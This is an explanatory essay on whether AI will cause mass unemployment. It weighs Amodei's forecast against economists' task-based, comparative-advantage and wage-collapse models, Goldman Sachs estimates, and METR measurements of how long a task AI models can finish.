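Amodei points out that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all of it for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery. Past job losses support his view that faster change is more painful. Farm employment declined over generations without causing lasting mass unemployment, while a much smaller but faster loss of factory jobs did damage that lasted at least two decades.

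Like the workers in Amodei's example who do the last 10 percent of a job, bank tellers kept their jobs by doing what cash machines could not, such as opening accounts and sorting out disputed payments. Cash machines did not gain these abilities, but AI companies look for the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them. Amodei says most such weaknesses disappear quickly, often within months. If he is right, the jobs that form around AI's weaknesses will not last long enough for people to build careers in them.

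Amodei's argument about ability is weaker. He thinks AI is moving from low to high ability in many fields at once, as it went from mediocre to very strong at coding. People can retrain for another trade but can't easily become more intelligent, so he worries about an "underclass" with no work or very low pay. Autor and Thompson show that automation does not always hurt the less skilled. Over about forty years, software took over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job, and the number of clerks fell by 32 percent while their wages rose by 39 percent. Scanners and tracking systems took over the difficult parts of an inventory clerk's job. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent, but their numbers rose by 175 percent because more people could do the work.

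By the same logic, Autor and Thompson expect AI to lower the pay of junior programmers but possibly increase their number, since people who know what they want to build will no longer need deep technical training. Amodei predicts nearly the opposite for entry-level jobs. Autor and Thompson's forecast holds only while some of the work still needs a person.

The most serious of Amodei's reasons is the breadth of AI's abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so if a technology disrupted only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two. AI may disrupt all three at once. Farm workers who moved to factories found new work that they could do and machines could not yet do. Amodei expects AI to be good at the new jobs too, which would make it a general substitute for human labor.

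This is also why Korinek says displaced workers would have "nothing to switch to". In the past, someone had to design a new machine for each new task, so people could do the work for years or decades before it was automated. A system that learns from examples could learn the new task before most people had finished retraining for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs."

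Amodei doubts that physical jobs are safe for long, because powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but he doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone. Like Korinek, he thinks that even if people keep a relative advantage in some tasks, the pay could be very low.

### How the economists reply

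Autor and Thompson argue that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. Few farmers in 1900 could have pictured an economy with millions of software engineers and cosmetologists. They also argue that there is no fixed amount of expertise to master, just as there is no fixed amount of work, and that someone will still have to decide which problems AI should solve.

This is a fair answer to people who expect mass unemployment only because they can't imagine what work people would do. It does not answer Korinek, who accepts that there will be new jobs but doubts that people will do them. Autor and Thompson give an example from chess of how that could happen. For a short time, teams of a human and a computer played better than either could alone, until the computers improved enough to play as well without the human.

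They also agree with Amodei that modern AI, unlike earlier technology, can learn from examples to do things people know how to do but can't explain, such as making a persuasive argument. Until recently, machines could not do such work because programmers had to spell out every step. Autor and Thompson therefore take seriously a future in which human labor loses its economic value, although they do not say how likely it is.

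History offers good evidence that demand for work is not fixed, and that an economy can lose most of its jobs in one sector without lasting unemployment if it has several decades to adjust. It offers little evidence that displaced workers will recover, or that an economy can adjust within five years. It also can't show whether people will keep the new jobs, because no earlier machine could learn a new job by itself.

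Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that in 2030 most adults will still be working, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Their 2030 forecast conflicts only with the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. If the share of Americans in the labor force stayed the same, about 56 percent of those aged 16 and over would have jobs at 10 percent unemployment, and just under half would at 20 percent.

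## Economic models in which AI takes over some tasks

Economists also put the case for a mild effect into equations, which make it easier to see what a forecast depends on. Much of their work on AI starts from a task-based model by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, producing any good or service takes many tasks, and employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

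### What happens when a machine takes over a task

If a law firm spends ten hours of staff time on each contract and AI takes over three of those hours, each contract needs 30 percent less labor. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of work the displacement effect.

The contract also gets cheaper. If AI does each hour's worth of work for $10, the cost falls from $1,000 to $730. Clients buy more contracts or spend the savings on something else, and either way employers need more people for the tasks machines can't do. This productivity effect can outweigh the displacement. But if AI costs $90 for the same work, the contract still costs $970. Workers fare worst when AI is barely good enough to replace them, because they lose just as many hours while clients save only 3 percent and have little extra to spend.

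Workers may also be displaced before productivity rises. Jones and Tonetti, who use a task-based model to account for past growth, point out that when automation is gradual, firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, which rises only as the machine gets cheaper. But if AI is already far cheaper than a person when it first becomes able to do a task, productivity rises at once.

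Technology also creates new tasks for people. The law firm might hire someone to check the AI's drafts, or start offering a service that used to be too expensive. Acemoglu's example is podcasts, which "massively expanded the demand for news" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). In the model, automation lowers the share of income that goes to workers, and only new tasks raise it again.

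Employment grows if the productivity effect and the new tasks together outweigh the displacement. Nothing in the model guarantees that they will.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024 Acemoglu used the model to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. The final version, by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a form of Hulten's theorem, which for small changes reduces the whole economy to one multiplication:

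gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Part of that work worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% |
| Share of tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Saving in total costs, with labor at a little over half of costs | 14.4% |
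| Gain in total factor productivity (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 0.66 percent gain is the total for the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate a little, because the experiments behind the 27 percent tested easy tasks with clear answers. In June 2026 Lichtenberg gave Acemoglu's estimate as about 0.55 percent, with a rise of 1 to 1.5 percent in GDP.

The calculation estimates output, but it also implies a rough figure for jobs. Saving 27 percent of the labor on 4.6 percent of tasks saves about 1.2 percent of all labor, equivalent to 2 million jobs if output stays the same. With ten times the task share, 46 percent, the same model gives a productivity gain of 6.6 percent and labor savings equivalent to about 20 million jobs, so the forecast depends on the inputs.

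Those inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier. The 27 percent is the average from two experiments, on professional writing and customer support, that used systems older than GPT-4. The exposure estimate considered GPT-4-era language models and software that people might build on them. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that low estimates of AI's economic effect consider only recent models, while many AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn almost any intellectual task a person can do. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent does not estimate the effect of such a system.

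The multiplication also gets less accurate as the changes get larger, because it uses each task's share of costs from before AI arrived. Those shares can change when some tasks become much cheaper, and the result depends on how firms respond. The table compares the formula with two exact calculations. In the first, firms keep using every task in the same proportions. In the second, they use more of the tasks that got cheaper, so each task's share of spending stays the same.

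| Tasks affected | Cost saving | Simple formula | Same proportions | More of the cheaper tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.72% |
| 46% | 14.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| 46% | 90% | 41% | 71% | 188% |

The shortcut works for Acemoglu's own inputs, and it still works reasonably well with ten times as many tasks. It fails when the savings are very large, which is the case Amodei has in mind. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any growth from AI speeding up scientific research.

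### What Acemoglu expects now

Acemoglu has kept his estimate low as AI has improved. In a July 2026 essay, which 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026) presents in Chinese, he wrote that AI might fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. That period ends in 2036, two years later than the period in his earlier estimate.

His reasons concern adoption more than what AI can do in a demonstration. According to the essay, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could transcribe speech with 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit from it for two decades. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Acemoglu said that most large employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the AI models. Software engineering is an exception, because programmers can write good instructions and check the results themselves.

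Neil Thompson, Autor's co-author, made a similar argument on the podcast. AI might handle check-in at a doctor's office, but once a patient wants medical advice, the system needs access to private records. Even a system that works may cost more to run than it saves. The 23 percent figure in Acemoglu's calculation came from Thompson's lab.

Better AI models might weaken these arguments. Acemoglu himself said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make possible more of the applications that employers lack. But better models do not refute the arguments, because a model can improve for years without becoming easy to install.

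His forecast for jobs is less reassuring than his forecast for productivity. He told Goldman that he expected net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. Four percent of current employment is 6.5 million jobs. If everyone who lost one kept looking for work, unemployment would reach almost 8 percent, below Amodei's range but far above Goldman's forecast. He considered customer service and back-office staff the most vulnerable and put their number at 8 or 9 million. He expected larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers. A breakthrough in robotics could add to those losses, since physical tasks make up about half of all work.

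By October 2026 Acemoglu sounded more worried. *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) included him among economists warning that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course. That would be about 12 percent, which is within Amodei's range but over a longer period. Later that month, РИА Новости's *Нобелевский лауреат предрек уничтожение рынка труда из-за ИИ* (2026) reported that he had told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that there would be no labor market left if AI even came close to superintelligence, and that this threat could arise within ten years. The Russian headline omits the condition and presents his remark as a prediction that AI will destroy the labor market.

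All of these statements are hard to reconcile. Tripling unemployment would put another 8 percent of the labor force out of work, more than the 5 percent of work he thought AI might fully replace. He may have been describing two scenarios, one with tools like today's and one in which AI companies come close to what they are trying to build. Both October reports are second-hand, so the July essay is a more reliable source for what he expects.

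### When cheaper work creates more jobs

How far the productivity effect protects an occupation depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces, and prices halve. If the elasticity is *e*, customers buy 2^e times as much. Each unit takes half as much labor as before, so employment is multiplied by 2^e ÷ 2, or:

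2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if productivity doubles | Employment if productivity rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as many jobs | 0.32 times |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |

The last column corresponds to Amodei's example from May 2026, in which AI does 90 percent of a job and people become ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, whose arguments Amodei mentioned, calls the labor equivalent the "Jevons employment effect." In Lichtenberg's account of the argument, AI makes legal services cheaper, so more people use them and the country needs more lawyers.

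The arithmetic predicts job growth only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Below 1, it predicts job losses, which get worse as AI makes people more productive. In nineteenth-century weaving, machines eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, and jobs quadrupled. That implies an elasticity of about 1.35 if cheaper cloth explains all of the growth, but rising incomes and a growing population must explain some of it, so the true figure was lower. Nobody can measure the elasticity for most office work at a tenth of its present price, because no one has sold it that cheaply.

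The table also assumes that prices fall as fast as productivity rises, which makes its employment results too optimistic, because many firms spend a large part of their budget on things other than pay. Where salaries are half of costs, doubling productivity lowers the cost of each unit by only 25 percent, even if the AI is free. If the firm passes on the whole saving and the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 54 percent more and employment still falls by 23 percent. Keeping everyone employed would take an elasticity of about 2.4. If the firm keeps the savings as profit, customers have no added reason to buy more. Amodei acknowledged on stage that companies can either do the same with fewer resources or do more with the ones they have, and said that the second option "requires creativity."

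Applying Jevons to labor has a further problem. Britain used more coal, which engines still needed. If customers want ten times as many contracts and AI can write all of them, AI will meet the extra demand and lawyers will gain nothing. For workers to benefit, demand has to grow for work that still includes people.

A low elasticity in one occupation need not cause mass unemployment, though, because customers can use the money they save to pay for other people's work. But Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) found that job growth where AI helps people had not yet offset the losses where it replaces them. The net loss over the previous year was about 16,000 jobs a month, which had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

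### Tasks that only people can do

Amodei's example also depends on a bottleneck, a task that AI can't do and that the product can't do without. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people must do the rest, output per person can rise by a factor of at most:

1 / (1 − p)

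When AI does half of the work, people can at most double their output, however fast the AI is. The limit rises to ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. This is why Acemoglu, who doubts that AGI is near, told Fortune that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI."

Bottlenecks can also raise pay. Suppose AI now does nine of the ten hours of work on each of the law firm's contracts for almost nothing. The remaining hour of a lawyer's time, which used to be a tenth of a contract's cost, is now nearly all of it. If clients want more than ten times as many contracts, the firm needs more lawyers than before, and it can afford to pay them more because their time is the only limit on how many contracts it can produce.

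Lawyers get the higher pay only if few other people can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern among accounting and inventory clerks, and Thompson added two more examples on the podcast. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of a taxi driver's job, and there are now far more drivers, who earn less. Spell-checkers took over the easy part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders, who earned more. A junior lawyer's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether AI takes over the routine searches or the legal judgment.

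The bottleneck protects workers only until AI can do the remaining tasks. With enough demand, employment can keep growing as AI goes from doing 90 percent of a job to 99 percent, then collapse when AI can do the last 1 percent, as in Amodei's account of farming. Models with no remaining bottleneck produce very different forecasts for wages and growth.

### How Goldman Sachs gets to a small rise in unemployment

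Goldman's economists expect AI to do far more than Acemoglu does, yet they also forecast a mild effect on unemployment. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated from Department of Labor data that AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours, Fortune (2026) reported. They expect AI to raise labor productivity by 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent is for total factor productivity, but the difference in definition is far too small to explain the gap.

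Goldman's economists estimate job losses from a historical pattern. Each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years, according to the Miami Herald. By that rule, a 15 percent productivity gain would destroy 7.5 percent of jobs. Goldman published a lower estimate of 6 to 7 percent in January 2026 and a higher one of 9 percent, or 15 million workers, in June.

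In its base case from January, the bank spreads the losses over an adoption period of about ten years. Unemployment peaks about 0.6 points higher than it otherwise would, with a million more people out of work. If the losses came evenly, about 1.1 million people would lose their jobs each year, and they would have to find new work in about eleven months on average for only a million to be unemployed at any one time. That is nearly three times as long as the typical search in the earlier worked example, so Goldman is not assuming an easy transition.

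The rise in unemployment could reach about 1.2 points if adoption is quicker, or if AI replaces more labor than past technologies did, according to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*. Briggs told California Insider that if all the displacement happened within one to three years, unemployment would rise by 2 to 2.5 points, which he called "a pretty big macroeconomic shock." Even then, the rate would be about 6.5 percent.

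The small result depends mainly on displaced workers finding new jobs. If none of the 15 million did, and all of them kept looking, unemployment would be almost 13 percent. Goldman's displacement estimate is thus large enough to put unemployment in Amodei's range, though after ten years rather than five.

Briggs expects technology to keep creating new jobs, as it has in the past. He told the podcast that technology created the positions behind about 85 percent of job growth over the past 80 years, and that the economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. If job creation sped up by just 5 percent, he argued, it would absorb everyone AI displaced. His arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million in a decade. But an extra 1.5 million jobs a year is a large increase compared with the current net gain of 1 million, because most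 of the 30 million new jobs replace others that disappear in the same year.

Acemoglu disputed the assumption on the same podcast, saying there is "no general law of economics" that makes job creation match job destruction. He said creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. During those later decades, the share of men without a college degree who had a job fell considerably. He thought that if office workers now went through the same thing, that alone would produce the limited losses he expects. Many of the men who lost work stopped looking for it, so a repeat could do a lot of harm that the unemployment rate would not show.

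According to *Don’t expect an AI job apocalypse*, Goldman's economists expect any rise in unemployment to be temporary, provided that people keep an advantage over machines in some parts of the work. Amodei and Korinek doubt that such an advantage would earn most people a decent wage.

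## Economic models in which AI can do almost any job

The models in the previous section always leave some tasks to people. A few economists have worked out what would happen to pay if AI became the "general labor substitute" that Amodei expects. In most of their models people can still find work, but the economists disagree about how much it would pay.

### Wages when machines run out of hard tasks

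*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can.

Acemoglu's model relies on new tasks to restore demand for labor. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. For example, a prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, decides what the result should look like, drafts a request, reads the output and tries again. People did all of those things long before chatbots, so a machine that can do those tasks can do the new job too.

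Wages in the model depend on how scarce people are compared with machines. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and machines that can do as much as 1,000 workers. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of 20 workers, while each of the other 50 gets only two people. The human tasks hold everything up, so an extra worker is worth a lot. If machines can do 91 tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of 11 workers, and so does each of the nine that only people can do. People are then no scarcer than machines and earn no more than a machine with the same output. In general, workers lose their advantage when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches:

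machines / (machines + workers)

where one unit of machines does as much as one worker. In the paper's own example with ten times as many machines as workers, wages climb until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

Investment pushes the other way, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate it in four scenarios:

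| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise about as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, then a slow trickle | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

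Output grows about 2 percent a year under business as usual. In the baseline AGI scenario, growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year, a figure based on chosen parameters rather than data. Each year, a unit of machines yields 0.5 units of output and machines lose 10 percent of their value. People discount the future by 4 percent a year, and a measure of how much they dislike uneven consumption is set at 2. Growth is therefore (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18. With the same parameters, the wage collapses to about 36 percent of its starting level and stays there while output keeps growing.

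Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds as well as how far it goes. With these parameters, if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow 2 percent a year in the long run. Wages grow fastest when the rate is 9 percent. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse, even though machines never take over every task. Wages could therefore collapse even if skeptics are right that AI will never do everything.

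Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual. In a simulation where 10 percent of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about ten years. But if AI also speeds up research, productivity can grow so fast that wages recover from a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are realistic but do not model them together, so the long-run direction of wages remains open.

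The model assumes that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so AI lowers pay but never causes unemployment. It also assumes that a single typical household owns all the machines, so that household's income grows even as its wages collapse. The paper therefore supports Amodei's worry about the value of labor but not his unemployment figure.

### The price of computing as a limit on pay

Suppose $2 of computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work equally well. No employer then needs to pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour, and if the price of computing halves, so does that limit. The $2 has to cover the full cost of getting the same result, including catching the AI's mistakes, so the limit is higher if a cheap model needs expensive supervision.

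The limit applies to pay, so a bookkeeper who accepts $1.90 an hour can keep working. The limit also depends on what the computing is worth in other uses. If other customers would pay $200 for the same computing, the employer has to match them, and a bookkeeper at $50 an hour costs less.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted with clarifications in 2026, Noah Smith makes the best-known argument that people will keep their jobs. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues from comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. For example, an investor who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because the investor's time is worth more when spent on deals.

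In Smith's example, one gigaflop of computing can provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. The same computing could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Because the computing is worth more in engineering, the human doctor keeps the appointment despite providing a fifth as much value as the AI would.

The doctor's pay is safe only while the engineering work lasts. Suppose computing becomes so plentiful that the $2,000 uses run out, the price drops to $10, and clinics start buying it. An hour of the doctor's time does a fifth as much as the $10 of computing, so it is worth at most $2. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in something and can still find work, but it will pay no more than $2 an hour.

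Smith argues that this kind of glut won't happen because as AI produces more, society gets richer and wants to buy more, so the best uses of computing keep getting more valuable. The evidence so far is mixed. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the price of computing has halved about every 18 months for decades. He takes this to mean that people were running out of valuable uses almost as fast as chipmakers added capacity. But Patel noted that an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are now available. Recent prices support Smith's view, but three years is a short time in which to judge whether demand will keep up with supply.

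Smith also says his argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land wouldn't qualify, because people need those too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars still replaced them because they made better use of urban land and of the time people spent looking after horses. In the 2026 version of his essay, Smith makes a large concession by favoring laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

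The economist's usual reply to fears about jobs is therefore true and rather beside the point. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, observes that a job can always exist if someone will do it for little enough, and that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labor. In the standard equation he uses, the wage is proportional to:

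L^(a − 1) × K^b

where L is labor, including AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, and *a* and *b* measure how much each contributes to output. If *a* is 0.6 and labor grows tenfold while nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent. If *b* is 0.3, with land making up the rest, and capital grows tenfold too, the wage still falls by about 21 percent because there is no more land than before.

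Better technology could more than make up for that, and Barnett expects it to do so for many years after AGI arrives. But he guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These guesses depend mostly on his view of how soon technological progress will run into physical limits, since the equation doesn't give probabilities.

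### Restrepo's more hopeful result

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task-based model with Acemoglu, is more optimistic about wages. (He discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do any job, including physical ones, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

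He separates work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as energy production and science, from work that need not, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics. AI eventually takes on all of the first kind, because growth would be limited if that work depended on a fixed number of people. People may work alongside AI on the first kind, or keep some of the second kind to themselves.

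A worker who competes with AI earns what it would cost to do the same work with computing. In the bookkeeping example, the wage is therefore $2, which is also its upper limit, because an employer who couldn't find a bookkeeper would have to spend $2 on computing. Jobs that aren't automated pay less than it would cost to automate them, because so many people want those jobs. Restrepo writes that they offer continuity but not rising pay.

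Labor's share of national income falls toward zero because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together may one day perform 10^54. He puts their present capacity at about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That comparison would imply that computing will stay scarce for some time, but it is a poor guide to particular jobs, because a machine can do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computing a brain uses.

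Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of the economy's income falls. If workers receive 60 percent of an economy of 100, they get 60. If the economy grows to 1,000 and their share drops to 10 percent, they get 100.

Restrepo goes further and proves that in his model total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and kept producing as before, they would earn their old wages there. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone as productively as possible, the move can't raise total output, so these workers must already produce and earn at least as much in the economy with AI.

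The proof works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AI would help expand those supplies and because wages and rents combined would still rise. But part of that rise could be higher rents, which would hurt workers who pay rent.

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, while workers as a group lose nothing in Restrepo's, but the two results are compatible because they are measured against different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which people work without any computing, and his model has no other machines. Korinek and Suh start from an economy where plentiful machines have already made workers more valuable. With their parameters, the wage is 0.5 in an economy without machines, about 1.4 at the start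 of the simulation, and 0.5 again after the collapse. Their workers end up no worse off than people with no machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's theorem, but they lose almost two thirds of what they earned before AGI. Korinek and Suh's comparison is therefore more relevant to what will happen to today's wages.

Restrepo's guarantee also covers total wages, not each worker's wages. If computing is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn each task, employment in a task drops as soon as AI masters it. Workers whose skills are still needed may earn large premiums in the meantime, but pay for a skill always drops when AI learns the last task it is useful for. Amodei's forecast of rapid improvement across many fields resembles the case where computing is plentiful.

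### Goods that people want from other people

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls the jobs that depend on this preference the relational sector. It could be larger than the usual examples of ballerinas and baristas suggest. A doctor may hand the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI and still have a job if patients will pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

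Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the AI print kept about the same value. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, which is hard to sell in bulk. The results for art prints also may not apply to services like tax preparation.

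This preference would support wages generally only if people spent a large part of their growing incomes on satisfying it. Trammell doubts that they will. He says a Mongolian of several centuries ago might have expected that once machines made yogurt, yurts and transport cheap, people would spend everything they had left on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. He concedes that the share spent on human work could grow if people tire of automated goods faster than companies invent new ones. Imas says that economists lack the data on consumer demand to settle the question.

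Governments could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh give judges, priests and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if AI could do everything. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start to hold automation back around year 14. The lost output is small at first, but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

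### Unemployment, low pay and leaving work

Mass unemployment, very low wages and an end to the need to work would look quite different in the statistics, though people often treat them as one prediction. The same technology could produce any of them.

Take the bookkeeper again, and suppose that every other job open to this person also has a limit of $2 an hour.

| Rules and other income | What the bookkeeper does | Effect on the unemployment rate |
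|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage and no other income | Works for $2 an hour | None |
| A minimum wage of $7.25, as in US federal law | Keeps looking, but no employer can legally offer $2 | Rises |
| A basic income or investments large enough to live on | Stops looking | Almost none, but participation falls |

A minimum wage leads to unemployment instead of low pay, but only in jobs where people's work is worth less than the minimum. Union contracts and employers' reluctance to cut the pay of existing staff can have the same effect. Unemployment insurance generally goes only to people who are looking for work, so it keeps them in the official unemployment count. Pensions and disability benefits make it easier to leave the labor force.

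So even if AI makes many people's work nearly worthless, unemployment will reach 20 percent only if something stops wages from falling to match and the people affected keep looking for jobs. Two of the policies Amodei has called for would lower unemployment. A universal basic income lets people stop looking for work, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse job, encourages them to accept low wages.

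Whether people leave work voluntarily depends on who owns the machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once AI and robots fully substitute for labor, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and owning a cheap house gives them no income from automation. Without redistribution, these people could not afford to turn down a job at $2 an hour.

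Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, expect a better outcome in *Life after work*. They agree that full automation would make wages collapse, but they think most people would be much better off because wages are only one source of income. For that to happen, people who now live on their wages would need income from investments or the government.

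Low pay may also get less attention than unemployment. Imas thinks a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be treated as a national emergency and prompt quick spending, as the pandemic did. He considers a slow shift of workers into worse-paid jobs one of the worst scenarios, because it might never prompt that response.

None of these models can predict when these changes will happen. The 5 and 20 years in Korinek and Suh's scenarios come from a guess about AGI that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and works out where the economy ends up in the long run, while Trammell and Patel explicitly make no claim about when AGI will come. Barnett does give dates, but his estimate is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045, about fifteen years after Amodei's deadline.

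## Tests of what AI can do at work

For Amodei to be right, AI must soon be able to do most of what a junior office worker does. As evidence that it will, builders mainly cite AI's rapid improvement on tests of practical work, but the results depend heavily on the test. In 2026 the best models became able to finish programming tasks that take a person a week, yet the best score on a test of real freelance projects was 16 percent.

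### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the non-profit where Cunningham works, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It timed skilled people on software and research tasks, paying extra for speed or success. According to a review of the study on the blog emptysqua.re, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. METR then ran each AI model about eight times on each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

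A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The model may need only a few minutes.

METR's first study, in March 2025, covered twelve models and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since then:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
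| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

These figures come from successive versions of the test, so they are only roughly comparable. They also became less precise as the models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low.

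In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged the shortage of hard tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer tasks. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

If a 40-hour horizon kept doubling at that rate until May 2030, it would reach about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. At the original seven-month rate, it would reach about 2,560 hours, or 15 months. Few employers give a junior worker an assignment of even 15 months, so the exact rate matters less to Amodei's forecast than whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs.

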